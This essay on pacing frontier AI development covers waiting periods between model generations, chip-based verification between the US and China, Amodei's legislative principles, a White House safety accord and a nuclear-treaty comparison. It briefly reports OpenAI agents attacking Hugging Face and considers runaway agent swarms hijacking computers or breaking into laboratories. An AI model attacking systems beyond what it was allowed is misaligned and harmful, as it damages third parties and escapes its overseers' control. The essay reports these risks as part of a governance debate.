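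Governments could also slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor. A company could then build at most about four to six generations a year this way. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. These waits don't limit how much each generation improves, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

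Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research, while letting people keep the safe applications they already have. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that recommends a "verified slowdown" between the two countries. One of its supporters hopes to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

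### Checking compliance

Inspectors could compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips they find in data centres. Suppose a country owns five million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them. If each of the 100,000 missing chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they would reach Aguirre's cap in about 290 days. Imperfect records would therefore still allow a secret training run, but they could slow it enough to give spies a good chance of noticing. The chips would also use as much electricity as a small city, though a government could spread them over many ordinary-looking sites.

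This is a reason to favour simple limits. The blog Continuations argues for a "coarse but verifiable" agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join.

Counting chips cannot show whether researchers are using a new model during a waiting period. To check that, Amodei proposes *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees, as supervisors do in some banks. They could check training methods and report incidents as well as test finished models. It is much harder to imagine a Chinese company giving American evaluators that access, or an American company giving it to Chinese evaluators.

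| Check | What exists | What people have only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | American licences for exports of advanced chips | A register of chips in every country, and chips that report their location |
| Data-centre inspection | No inspections between the United States and China | Foreign inspectors, or AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies |
| Tests before release | Voluntary American reviews under a framework the White House declined to publish | Compulsory tests, with the power to stop a release or a training run |
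| Evaluators inside companies | Evaluators at Anthropic, and a matching pledge from OpenAI | A legal duty for every frontier company |
| Waiting period | Anthropic's 14-day trial | 60 to 90 days, by law |

Even the existing checks are incomplete. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

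A government can punish a rule-breaking company by blocking its models. The United States did something similar in June 2026, without a law on the pace of AI development. It effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before they returned, according to Fortune (2026).

No court could do the same to a superpower. The other side could resume its own development, cut off trade in chips, or sabotage the project, as Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest. These threats are more useful if the other side discovers a breach early. A country that worked at half speed for the 290 days its rival spent on a secret training run would have lost nearly five months of progress by the time it found out.

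### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The programmer Simon Willison noted that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

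The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a pause. Its signatories wanted to be able to slow down if they had to, which is easier to support than slowing down immediately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that many leading figures thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

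In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on every frontier laboratory to join a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. This raises a legal problem because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Customers have already sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of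 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that the second would need government help with the legal obstacles, and that compliance with the third would be hard to verify.

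By 30 November, Amodei wanted legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Safety standards would rise with a model's abilities, and officials could block the training or use of a model that did not meet them.

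Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and would delay it further if security had not improved enough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either date. The critic still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. The same objection applies to the 14-day wait, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt. Evaluators with access to the company's internal records could settle much of this.

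OpenAI responded to the first essay by matching the commitment on evaluators. A few hours after the second, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A limit on ability addresses the danger more directly than a waiting period. It is also much harder to enforce, because a developer cannot be sure how capable a model will be before training it, and researchers have no agreed way to measure intelligence far beyond their own.

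Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a different objection from the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who says Amodei wants officials to be able to stop a company's AI but says little about who would control those officials. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to shape the rules and shut out competitors. Independent courts and published decisions would help with the first problem. The second is harder to address, since rules that apply only to frontier developers exempt small companies only until they become serious competitors.

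### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei wants democracies to slow down and still keep a lead over China that is "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists Amodei's methods, which include refusing to sell China advanced chips, stopping smugglers and preventing unauthorised distillation. Anthropic had separately argued for a commanding lead by 2028, which it expects to prevent a destabilising contest between evenly matched rivals.

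These aims fit together as long as the controls work. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead, within the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives as the usual maximum, and work at half speed for a year, making six months of progress. If the controls hold Chinese companies to three-quarters speed, those companies make nine months of progress and the lead shrinks to six months. The lead would stay at nine months only if the controls slowed Chinese companies as much as the American companies slowed themselves. Chinese companies can still rent advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and Beijing can retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need.

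The aims are harder to combine once the United States asks China to sign an agreement. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, says Amodei is promoting an AI Cold War while denying it. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China's progress to get a deal that slows both countries. But a threat gives China a reason to sign only if signing would remove the threat. Amodei wants to pursue talks while "holding the line on export controls", which leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

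Amodei could reply that controls work whether or not China signs a treaty, which might fail or prove impossible to verify. That makes his plan reasonable for democracies that expect no agreement, but a poor opening offer for those that want one. He also calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi asks whether he would still oppose a pause if every relevant country took part, because his other reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, have nothing to do with China.

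### What governments have agreed

President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China, and China suspected that the slowdown was aimed at it. The state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping, but CoinGape's attribution is more specific. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, linked Amodei's position to competition from cheap Chinese models.

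The Chinese charge is partly fair, since Amodei openly wants to restrict China's access to chips and American models. But that does not make the safety concerns a pretext. Anthropic has delayed its own products and training, which a company interested only in holding back China would not need to do.

The two governments still agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, which the White House announced on 25 September after Xi's visit to Washington (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the agreement is not limited to systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one refers to AI rather than "super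 intelligence".

In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the work had begun and that he expected the countries to share methods for testing models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks, which did not include a date for a first meeting, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

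None of these commitments limits what either country may train. The incident channel could still help if an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, because officials in Washington could quickly tell Beijing that no government had ordered the attack. Beijing might not believe them, but it would have another explanation to investigate before responding.

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and have a committee of independent directors oversee this work. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed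 by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they also promised to ensure that their models do not hack systems "in unintended ways".

That promise applies directly to attacks nobody ordered. But the accord does not limit speed, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor or testing method. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both could say they had complied.

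### The nuclear comparison

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, has argued for an AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

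Critics reply that American protection did more than the treaty to produce this result. West Germany and Japan had less need for their own weapons because the United States promised to defend them. Taiwan's case supports the critics, since it joined the treaty but still worked secretly on a bomb until American pressure ended the programme in 1988. Sweden fits their account less well, since it gave up its plans without a formal American alliance. The two effects are hard to separate because many countries had both a treaty obligation and a protector, and inspections helped the protector find out who was cheating.

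If the critics are right, a treaty on AI would need to offer countries something valuable in return for restraint. The United States could give allies early access to defensive models and help repairing their networks if they controlled the release of dangerous models. This offer might appeal to the United Arab Emirates, which backs an open-source developer close to the frontier. But the protection would be worth less than a nuclear guarantee, because the threat of retaliation deters an invading army but not an anonymous ransomware gang.

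The comparison has two other weaknesses. Bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and impossible to copy, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them onto a hard drive. Chips are a closer match for uranium than models are. The treaty also did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s. An AI treaty of this kind could slow the spread of models to new countries and groups while the leaders kept building more capable ones. A slowdown among the leaders would be more like the later agreements in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles.

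### What states could do about criminals

An agreement to slow AI development would not bind criminals directly, just as the nuclear treaty does not bind terrorists. States have addressed that gap by accepting a duty to control people on their own territory. Since 2004, a UN Security Council resolution has required every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. An AI agreement could likewise require governments to control the companies and computers that criminals depend on.

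Open-weight models matter most here, and the strongest are Chinese, so an agreement without China would not cover them. Such an agreement would not have to ban open release. Forkast reports that Amodei wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and argues that the cost of compliance would favour established companies. Anthropic says it has never supported a ban on open weights. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft have warned against restricting them.

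As a middle course, governments could delay the release of a dangerous model's weights while defenders use it to make repairs. Suppose they added six months to the current lag of about seven months. In the earlier illustration, organisations that fix half of their remaining flaws every three months would reduce the share still open from 20% to 5%. Those that take a year to fix half would reduce it only from 67% to 47%.

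States could also set minimum standards for guarding model weights, so that thieves could not turn to the most careless developer. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved its sensitive training to isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, but other companies are not obliged to do the same. A shared standard would do little to stop the signatories' own spies from stealing weights unless the signatories also promised not to steal, and such a promise would be almost impossible to check.

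Screening customers works better when every supplier does it. The attacker whom Claude and OpenAI's models refused turned to DeepSeek. If Chinese and American companies both checked who was using their most capable hacking tools, and warned each other about banned users, he would have had fewer alternatives. Companies that rent out chips could run similar checks on large customers. Attackers could still use stolen accounts, and overly strict screening would keep out small defenders in an emergency.

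Police in countries that shelter gangs could do more to stop them than any software restriction, if their governments wanted them to. In January 2022, Russian authorities arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and this cooperation largely ended. North Korea is a harder case because its government profits from thefts by hackers. Under an agreement on AI, countries that shelter criminals could lose access to chips or advanced models, but that threat gives little leverage over a country that already has access to neither.

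### Models already on criminals' computers

No agreement could recall the models that criminals have already downloaded. Police can seize a gang's computers if they find them, but another gang may have the same files. Limits on new chips would not stop machines that are already running.

Defenders can run the same models on their own software, though, and fix the flaws they find. Over the years, this should make an old model much less useful against organisations that install their patches. It would remain dangerous to those that don't, and to anyone whose staff fall for a convincing email.

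### Would a pause help defenders?

People who favour a slowdown expect defenders to use the time to catch up. Suppose each new generation of models exposes another 1,000 flaws in a country's software, and users fix half of the open flaws every six months. With a new generation every six months, the number of open flaws eventually cycles between 2,000 just after each arrival and 1,000 just before the next. With a new generation once a year, it cycles between about 1,330 and about 330.

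Opponents of a pause expect it to leave defenders weaker by making them wait for better tools. The same illustration partly supports them. If better AI let users fix half of the open flaws in three months instead of six, new models could keep arriving every six months and the numbers would be the same as under the slowdown. Amodei himself writes that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

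The disagreement depends partly on what delays repairs. A software company short of programmers would gain from an AI that writes better patches. A hospital that can't switch off its scanners to install an update would probably gain more from extra time. To help, a slowdown would also have to cover whoever supplies attackers with AI. If a hostile state kept developing AI in secret, or open-weight developers outside the agreement continued to improve their models, defenders would be using older tools against new attacks.

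Some rules could give defenders both time and better tools. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts security work, so its researchers can use a new model to look for flaws before they use it to build a successor. A law could extend that exemption to hospitals, software maintainers and other outside defenders during a 60-to-90-day wait, but each organisation given early access would add to the risk of the model leaking.
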